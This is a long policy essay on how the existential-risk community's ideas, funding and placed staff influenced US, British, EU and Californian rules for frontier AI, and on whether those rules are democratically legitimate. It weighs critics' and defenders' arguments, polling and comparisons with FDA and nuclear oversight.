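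The European law was adopted in 2024 and has remained in place under a new Parliament and Commission. Newsom's term as governor of California ends in January 2027. His successor could enforce the state's law less eagerly but could not repeal it alone. Congress is a larger threat to the state laws because it could override them all with a federal statute.

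## What the existential-risk community contributed and how much it decided

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at the RAND Corporation, suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations to a Senate subcommittee. Six weeks later, Executive Order 14110 introduced the same threshold. RAND, a non-profit that has advised the US government for about 75 years, had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely aligned with effective altruism. Critics, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, saw such links as evidence that a small network had shaped American AI policy to suit its funders.

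The existential-risk community influenced policy through its ideas, its money and the people it placed in government. Public records show many of these connections, but not what officials would have decided without them.

### How the community developed its ideas

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the community produces its ideas and passes them on by examining four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

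They found that these activities reinforce one another. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a university group, reads the book *Superintelligence* and follows debates on online forums about AI and the future of humanity. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and in the evenings reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The forums have given the student a moral purpose, a career and research to read. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's ideas will keep reaching the people who make decisions about AI, because its members now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations.

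In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, sped this up with grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund dissolved later that year when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but the community continued to grow.

Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and did not examine others in depth, such as the researchers who study bias and other present-day harms of AI. Their work therefore explains how the ideas formed and spread but can't show that these ideas influenced officials more than rival ones did. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites them but makes a stronger claim, that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

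The community also did much of this work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this freed researchers from academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. One of those strengths is regular criticism from people who don't share a field's assumptions. A government that adopted the community's ideas could not assume that such critics had tested them.

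Several of these ideas, including the self-replication test, frontier safety policies and compute thresholds, later appeared in official rules. Other parts of the rules had more than one source, since governments worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks long before AI safety organisations existed.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced its grants to several institutions that advise the US government on AI.

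The largest grants went to Georgetown's CSET, which received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, together almost all its funding. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, received $5.2 million in late 2022. In May 2023 it organised a public letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", which leading figures at AI companies signed.

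The foundation also had ties to the companies that new rules would govern. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI policy work, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario.

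Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that financial interests motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. He said that many grantees working on AI policy did not particularly share the foundation's concerns about catastrophe. The grant to OpenAI had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would raise costs for OpenAI and Anthropic, to the advantage of smaller developers.

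Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic to make AI safer, the same reason he funded non-profits, and promised to give any returns to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The transfer addresses the charge that he stood to profit personally, but it left his charity with shares in a company that the rules govern.

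CSET and RAND both told Politico that funders had no control over their findings, but a foundation can have influence without such control. As the Washington Examiner points out, donors often choose people who already agree with them, which gives the donors' preferences more weight in policy debates. Grants also determine how many people work full time on a subject when officials ask for advice. Funding does not guarantee agreement. A RAND researcher wrote in Scientific American that his team doubted the value of forecasts of human extinction from AI when it began studying how extinction might happen.

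Critics were more concerned about the subjects that got less attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would pay attention to AI for a short time and might get only one chance to legislate. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic and immediate risks at the same time.

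Order 14110 gives each side some support. It had sections on workers, civil rights and privacy, so it did not address only the most extreme risks. But all the reporting duties it placed on AI developers were in section 4, on safety and security.

### Fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy also helped put people into government. In 2022 it effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in public offices, and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows.

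By October 2023 Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers. Others worked for two congressional committees and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

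Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He said congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit it. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that appeared independent.

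Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals. He said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, its fellows held a range of views on those risks, and it did not direct anyone to a particular congressional office. He also said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from there. Levine said Horizon's founders had run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation, and that even then the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Both men pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

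Politico found a document from August 2022 that complicates this defence. Open Philanthropy said in it that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

The congressional offices said that elected members and senior staff made the decisions. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow had little involvement in AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories. A fellow can still affect a bill by choosing which experts a senator meets or which options appear in a memo, but no published evidence links a particular clause to a Horizon fellow.

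Supporters and critics of the network agreed that Congress accepted this help because it had too few staff who understood the technology. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and he hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Until then, Congress has to get much of its technical advice from organisations that can afford to supply it, mostly foundations and companies. Foundations outside effective altruism have also taken advantage of the government's shortage of experts. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office.

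### Matheny and Buchanan

The executive branch can borrow experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Matheny, who had founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that he used the act to bring in Ben Buchanan, then at CSET, to help write AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it monthly, so taxpayers covered the cost. Horizon, by contrast, paid its fellows in Congress itself.

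Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Cruz argued that staff on such loans were shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had worked throughout his career to ensure that the United States, not China, led the world in AI and that the technology was safe, secure and trustworthy. He said he had followed every legal and ethical rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also said Congress had passed the act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked RAND for Matheny's comments but reported no reply from him.

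Khan and Flynn called for restricting chipmaking exports in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so the dates support Buchanan's claim that CSET did not adopt the idea to please that company. Open Philanthropy's influence is harder to dismiss, because its grants had funded CSET, where Buchanan and Khan worked.

The careers of the people involved also make it hard to separate the existential-risk community from the security establishment. Matheny (2023) told a Senate committee that he had been an assistant director of national intelligence and had run the intelligence agencies' advanced research programme. Alstott had managed projects in the same programme, and both men had ties to effective altruism. When they warned that AI could help terrorists start a pandemic, they could have been speaking for either group.

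### Appointments to the state testing bodies

In Britain, people who feared an AI catastrophe held official positions from the start. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in April 2023 of a race to build "God-like AI", became chair of the government's taskforce that June. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. Politico concluded that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

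That description fits the taskforce's research agenda better than its legal position. The board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Ministers decided whether the taskforce would continue and how much it could spend. They never gave it the power to make companies hand over their models, a power that people worried about extinction had good reason to want.

In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile opinion piece in The Federalist, treated the appointment as proof that a radical movement had captured a neutral agency. But Christiano was also one of the few people who had tested models for catastrophic abilities, so a government that wanted such tests would have considered him regardless of its view of effective altruism.

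### RAND and Executive Order 14110

RAND's part in Order 14110 is the best-documented case of the community's influence on a binding rule. In April 2023 Alstott circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told recipients it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not yet final.

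Alstott testified on September 19, 2023, and Biden signed the order on October 30. That December, a second Politico article reported that RAND had played a key part in writing the order. Cruz summarised the article in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released the following September. According to the letter, Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. Matheny had said that RAND helped with the order days before Biden signed it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

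The text of section 4 in the Federal Register (2023) does not support Cruz's claim that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners must report clusters above 10^20 operations a second; planned identity checks cover only foreign customers |
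| Developers must protect frontier models from theft, perhaps starting at 10^26 operations | Developers must report how they protect models above 10^26 operations, but no level of protection is compulsory |
| Independent assessors examine frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers report the results of red-teaming; nobody can hold a model back |
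| A legal safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No safe harbour |
| Companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines to make it must identify their customers | A framework encourages DNA suppliers to screen customers |
| Suppliers must screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening, with no set length; federal research funders are to require purchases from suppliers that follow it |

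The order addressed the subjects of five recommendations but adopted none of them in full. It dropped the most demanding one, an outside review that Alstott had compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. It also set the threshold for computing clusters at the equivalent of about 320,000 A100 chips, 32 times the number Alstott had suggested. The gap would be smaller with faster chips, but still large.

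The shared figure of 10^26 is stronger evidence of RAND's influence, because two groups working separately would be unlikely to choose the same power of ten for the same purpose. But it doesn't show who proposed it first. If RAND was already sending drafts to the White House in September, Alstott's testimony may have repeated a number that he and officials had discussed.

Other provisions of the order had public precedents. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre that studied the security of model weights, said that companies had already promised to protect their weights in the White House commitments of July 2023. He said that his centre had not been directly involved in the order and had not known about it, though its work may have indirectly influenced parts unrelated to security. Nevo found Politico's tone conspiratorial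 and said of advising policymakers, "It is literally what we do." He said that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them.

Hiday said that Open Philanthropy's grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict rules prevented any funder from influencing its work. Matheny also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that chooses part of the company's board. Hiday said RAND had reviewed that position for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest in the company. Cruz weakens his case on this subject when his letter calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, because the foundation's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna and the companies did not control it.

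The White House had also invited public comment on national AI priorities in May 2023. CNAS's *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023) recommended risk assessments and evaluations around the release of frontier models. If RAND had stayed out, officials could have taken similar proposals from there. But CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, had also received grants from Open Philanthropy, and the people most likely to replace RAND as a drafter often had the same funder.

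### Other reasons governments acted

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 best explains when governments acted. Researchers had been writing about chips as a policy tool since 2018, but their work produced no law on frontier models before millions of people had used a chatbot. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the United States, Britain and the European Union had all acted. Officials wanted proposals quickly, which gave the community an advantage because it had spent years preparing some. ChatGPT's effect on the timing is therefore compatible with the community's influence on what the rules contained.

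AI companies had their own interests. They negotiated the July 2023 commitments directly with the White House, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to license advanced developers. But companies with ties to the community disagreed with one another. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners".

California's SB 1047 divided them further. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, while OpenAI, which had once received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, opposed it. The community helped get this demanding bill to Governor Newsom but could not prevent his veto. He later signed the milder SB 53, so the community had more success with rules requiring companies to disclose information than with rules that could stop companies.

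### Testing under a hostile administration

Trump's second administration was a harder test of the community's influence, because it distrusted this network. In February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and surveillance. In April Collin Burns lost his post as CAISI's director after four days.

Accounts of Burns's removal differ. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House forced him out after realising he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official gave a milder account to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still being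 hired. The department chose Chris Fall instead. In both accounts, a man with links to the leading safety-focused company could not keep the position.

The government nevertheless widened its testing weeks later, when CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Fortune (2026) described Trump's team as close to adopting many of the Biden-era policies it had criticised. After Trump signed Order 14409 in June, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Order 14110.

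The immediate reason was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's fear that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model seriously and helped reopen contact with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A White House team spent months negotiating a plan for extended government review of new models. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, then persuaded him to scrap it in a last-minute call. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also lobbied against it, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Security officials won back some of what they wanted in the June order, and neither they nor the plan's opponents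 belonged to the existential-risk community.

However, these officials inherited a testing centre, agreements with companies and the practice of examining models before release, all of which people from the community had helped build. OpenAI also urged the administration to preserve CAISI's powers, and the Republican senator Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's research strengthened American competitiveness.

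Their support did not protect the centre's independence. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new order. They had also made it remove the announcement of its May agreements. Fall resigned in July after three months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent leader. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

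The differences between the two presidents' orders give some idea of what governments might have done without the existential-risk community. Trump's officials were worried about hacking, so they ordered a hacking test, but they did not include loss of control or set a compute threshold. The comparison is imperfect because they had inherited the earlier system and wanted to distance themselves from Biden. Still, it suggests that national security fears could have led to some testing before release once a model as capable as Mythos appeared. The community got testing in place about three years earlier, and it got self-replication and the 10^26 threshold into rules that security officials would probably have written differently on their own.

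## Whether the rules have democratic authority

Legislators take advice from small groups of specialists on most technical subjects, so the existential-risk community's influence does not by itself make the rules for frontier models undemocratic. Critics object more specifically that an unrepresentative group chose which dangers the rules address, that fear of extinction drew attention away from other harms, that officials made important decisions in secret, and that most countries had no say. Defenders answer that elected legislatures passed several of the laws, that the public wants rules, and that the companies would otherwise decide alone.

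### Who chose the dangers

Two existential risk researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the fullest case against the field's democratic legitimacy. *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that the study of existential risk relied on values few people share. Cremer and Kemp wrote before any government had adopted a compute threshold for frontier models, so their argument concerns the field's ideas and does not automatically apply to the later rules.

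"Democratising Risk" starts from the premise that one outlook, the "techno-utopian approach", dominates existential risk studies. This outlook combines transhumanism, which values exploring enhanced or posthuman forms of life, with total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermism, the view that the far future can matter more than people alive today.

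Cremer and Kemp argue that these views are rare. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men.

The next premise is that these values affect the advice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential catastrophe broadly enough to include a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Anyone who accepts this definition has a reason to keep developing advanced AI, even at some risk. Cremer and Kemp point out that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet recommends research on making it safe rather than a moratorium or democratic control. Their last premise is that the people who bear a risk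 should help decide whether to take it. They conclude that giving a tiny minority privileged influence over humanity's future is undemocratic and dangerous.

The premise about values is the weakest one when applied to the official tests. People can want to prevent a biological attack without having an opinion on posthumans. Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people would agree that extinction is bad, but expect more disagreement about which futures are worth protecting. The laws mostly deal with mass deaths, large cyberattacks and loss of control, which would harm people alive now. Legislators also set their own thresholds. Shevlane and colleagues called damage "extreme" if it reached hundreds of billions of dollars, while California's SB 1047 would have covered a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

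Officials adopted only part of what specialists proposed. Barnes had hoped to give governments a complete standard, but the White House left out the independent reviews that RAND's Alstott had recommended, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and legislators removed the audits from SB 53. However, American officials mostly cut parts of these proposals and seldom started from a different list of dangers.

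The objection is stronger when it concerns how much risk to accept. The physicist Adrian Kent raised this problem in 2000, after scientists assessed whether particle experiments could cause a global catastrophe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he complained that the people running the experiments chose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists applied their own standards of acceptable risk, which might not match those of the public or even of experts in risk analysis. Similarly, a biologist can estimate how much a model would help a novice make a weapon, but that expertise doesn't determine how much extra danger the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. SB 53 leaves much of that decision to the companies.

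Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the wrong kind of expertise was also a problem. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions about AI's dangers, and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. A test might show that a model writes convincing phishing messages, for example, but the damage also depends on email filters, banks and the police. According to Stanford Ethics in Society, participants in a workshop that Lazar helped organise noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, though they were unsure exactly what role such groups should play.

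Some critics reject this broader meaning of safety. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who called it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to put human extinction in the same category as the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures. He is right that the problems differ and may need different experts. But the narrower meaning leaves out some harms. Tech Policy Press observes that a model could count as safe under SB 1047 and still fail the Blueprint's standard, which also covers discrimination. A legislature can avoid this dispute by naming the harms a law covers, but it still has to decide what to do about the others.

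### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

According to the displacement argument, attention is limited, so more attention to extinction leaves less for bias, jobs and privacy. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it isn't existential for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

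Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that safety testing before release took up much of the discussion at the summit. They would have asked who controls the technology, who decides when to deploy it and who benefits. Companies also had to divide their resources. *AI safety on whose terms?* noted that they were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems.

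In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk displace public concern about AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate should not be "either-or".

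This is good evidence against the claim that alarming headlines make people forget about bias, but little evidence about legislators' agendas. A reader can worry more about one problem without worrying less about another, but a committee has to divide a fixed number of hearings and staff between them. Legislators also spend years with lobbyists and advisers, which is very different from reading a few headlines. Testing the claim about legislators would require comparing the hearings, bills and staff time they gave to each kind of harm before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

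Government policies give mixed evidence on whether attention to catastrophic risks displaces attention to other harms. The EU AI Act kept its rules on uses such as hiring when legislators added rules for the most advanced models, and Biden's Order 14110 covered civil rights as well as catastrophic risks. But Britain's AISI moved away from work on bias in 2025, and Trump's Order 14409 covers only hacking. In both of these cases, however, security concerns displaced the other harms, and Trump's order also left out loss of control.

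### Closed forums and a classified test

People can only challenge a decision if they know what officials decided and why. In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums that were closed to the public and the press. Senators heard from company leaders, researchers, unions and civil rights groups, and Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first forum.

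The forums covered jobs, elections and privacy as well as catastrophic risks, and they did not make law. Private discussion can also help people speak frankly. But at a public hearing, an outsider can hear a company's claim and send the committee a rebuttal. Holding the forums in private made that harder when many senators were forming their first opinions on the subject.

Order 14409 keeps part of the rule secret. The director of the NSA sets the classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that experts outside the process can't catch mistakes. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive early access to the models, so a company the government rejects can't tell whether officials treated it fairly. Because developers take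 part voluntarily, the secrecy restricts them less than a secret licensing rule would, but the public still can't know whether the test misses dangerous models.

Cremer and Kemp had warned about this kind of development, which they call "securitisation": an issue moves from ordinary politics to national security, where unelected military and intelligence officials have more control. Their main example is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president alone the authority to launch a nuclear attack, and to build an unprecedented system of secrecy. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They expect the threat of human extinction to be an even better excuse for emergency powers, since almost any measure seems minor by comparison.

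The comparison with Order 14409 is only partly accurate. The order put an intelligence agency in charge of the test, but it created no emergency powers and ruled out using the scheme to require licences. Officials were also reacting to a particular model's hacking ability, and they might have involved the NSA even if nobody had written about extinction.

Some of the secrecy is justified. If the government published the test questions, developers could train their models to answer them, and attackers could learn which abilities most worried the government. Those risks don't justify withholding the qualifications of the people who run the test, how often it produces wrong results, or how a developer can appeal.

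The Federation of American Scientists proposes using outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

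Outside assessors would double-check the NSA's work, which would take some time and money. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centres, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The published criteria would cover only the trusted partners, and the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model" would remain secret. The plan would therefore help more with catching errors than with letting the public debate the standard.

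### Countries without a vote

People almost everywhere can use frontier models, and a pandemic started with the help of one would spread across borders. Yet American, British and European institutions wrote most of the tests and thresholds. The Bletchley Declaration, one of the broadest agreements on the subject, had 28 signatories, while the United Nations has 193 member states. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of a May 2026 meeting with about 40 experts by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that attendees wanted participation to extend beyond Western institutions.

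Whether this is a democratic failure depends on who is owed a say, which could be everyone a decision affects or only the people it binds. SB 53 binds developers, not users in Kenya, so on the narrower view California does not need Kenyans' permission. The wider view is harder to apply, because it would also give foreigners a say in large countries' interest rates, farm subsidies and energy policies. But it is more persuasive when the possible harm is mass death, which people abroad cannot avoid by refusing to use the product.

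The lack of a vote for people in other countries is also a stronger argument for including more countries than for having no rules. Kenyans have no vote on California's threshold or on a company's decision to release a model. A strict Californian rule may protect them, while a weak one leaves them exposed to risks that other people accepted. Either way, they don't get to choose the tests. A country whose citizens speak languages that the model handles badly, or whose elections are easy to disrupt, might have prioritized different dangers.

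Countries have consented to unequal rules when they got something in return. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that states accept nuclear inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency's authority therefore has a basis in consent, although five nuclear powers have kept weapons that they deny to others. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited most countries' imports of advanced chips, came with no such agreement.

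Other governments can still write their own rules, as Australia plans to do. But a small country has less bargaining power than the European Union because a developer loses little by withdrawing from a small market.

### What the public says it wants

The best-known polling question on extinction comes from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 letter and asks whether the world should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. Among 89 people who attended a public event on the subject at Harvard, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards.

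The results differ so much between audiences that no single audience can be assumed to represent the public. The national poll is the most relevant of the three, but its question doesn't mention tests, thresholds or costs. It also compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so some respondents may have been agreeing that large disasters in general deserve attention.

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is better evidence of support for regulation, because respondents had to weigh safety against speed. But the question combined safety with data security, so people who mainly wanted their personal data protected could agree without caring about biological weapons.

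Evidence on what moves people to act is less favourable to the existential-risk community. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial that measured 3,467 British adults' willingness to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index that gave environmental harm 100, job loss scored 58 and extinction 14, the lowest of all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, similarly argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. It found that people were more concerned about harms closer to their lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

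People can reasonably want the government to prevent a danger they would never protest about, as they do with reactor accidents. A low score for extinction therefore doesn't mean the public opposes testing for it, but it makes it harder to claim that the current tests reflect the public's priorities. A more useful survey would ask people to compare many dangers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) did this by asking 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from discrimination to extinction.

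Polls give politicians a good reason to regulate frontier AI, but they can't show that the public chose the threshold of 10^26 operations or a particular biology test, because these surveys included no questions about either.

### Medicines, money and companies acting alone

Elected representatives, however, have voted for such thresholds. The European Parliament approved the AI Act by more than ten to one, and the legislatures of California and New York passed laws that use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Few members could have calculated a model's training compute themselves, just as few could judge a drug trial, but democracies often let elected members choose the purpose of a rule and leave the measurements to experts.

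Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the job of keeping unsafe products off the market, and the agency's staff judge the evidence. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and effective, the FDA's advisory committees meet in public, and the agency can recall devices that turn out to be harmful. Similarly, the British government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England decides the interest rate needed to meet it. Most people accept these arrangements without following the calculations.

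Frontier testing lacks some of the features that make this delegation acceptable. No statute defines the job of CAISI or AISI, so presidents and ministers can change it at will. Results are also harder to judge from outside. Anyone can see whether inflation has reached 10%, but if no AI-assisted attack occurs, the tests may have prevented one or there may never have been much danger. The public is therefore less able to correct the experts by looking at their record, and needs other ways to correct them.

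Rost compared frontier AI rules with older arrangements by asking the same six questions about each of six cases. The possible ratings, from best to worst, were strong, adequate, strained and failing. Legitimacy here means an arrangement justifies its decisions in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. Accountability requires an independent body that can obtain information, demand explanations and impose consequences. Non-domination means the people affected can challenge, review and override decisions.

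| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained |
| Britain's AISI | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing |

Rost considers the EU AI Act the most democratically authorised AI law in the world but still rates its legitimacy as strained. One reason is that unelected standards bodies turn broad legal terms such as "fairness" and "human oversight" into technical requirements. Critics also said that companies had better access than civil society groups when experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models. Parliament's vote for a law doesn't necessarily authorise every number and definition that others add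 later.

The ratings are the judgements of one analyst, Rost, who also devised the framework behind them. Rost acknowledges that the cases with the most capable AI also have the weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show which of the two causes the strain. The harsh rating for voluntary commitments rests partly on the claim that nobody outside the companies verifies their reports about themselves. Later in 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report, and six companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord. Neither step gave the public a way to override a company's decision, so the rating for non-domination is easier to defend.

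That rating is also the best argument for the rules. Without them, OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors would still choose which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept, and nobody could vote them out. As Abiri argues of Meta's Oversight Board, fairer procedures cannot give a company the right to set the rules. Anyone who objects to a few unelected researchers influencing legislators has more reason to object to company executives, who are also unelected, making these decisions without legislators.

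This comparison shows that a rule may be more democratic than no rule. It can't show that a particular rule is good enough, because almost anything an elected body does would pass this test.

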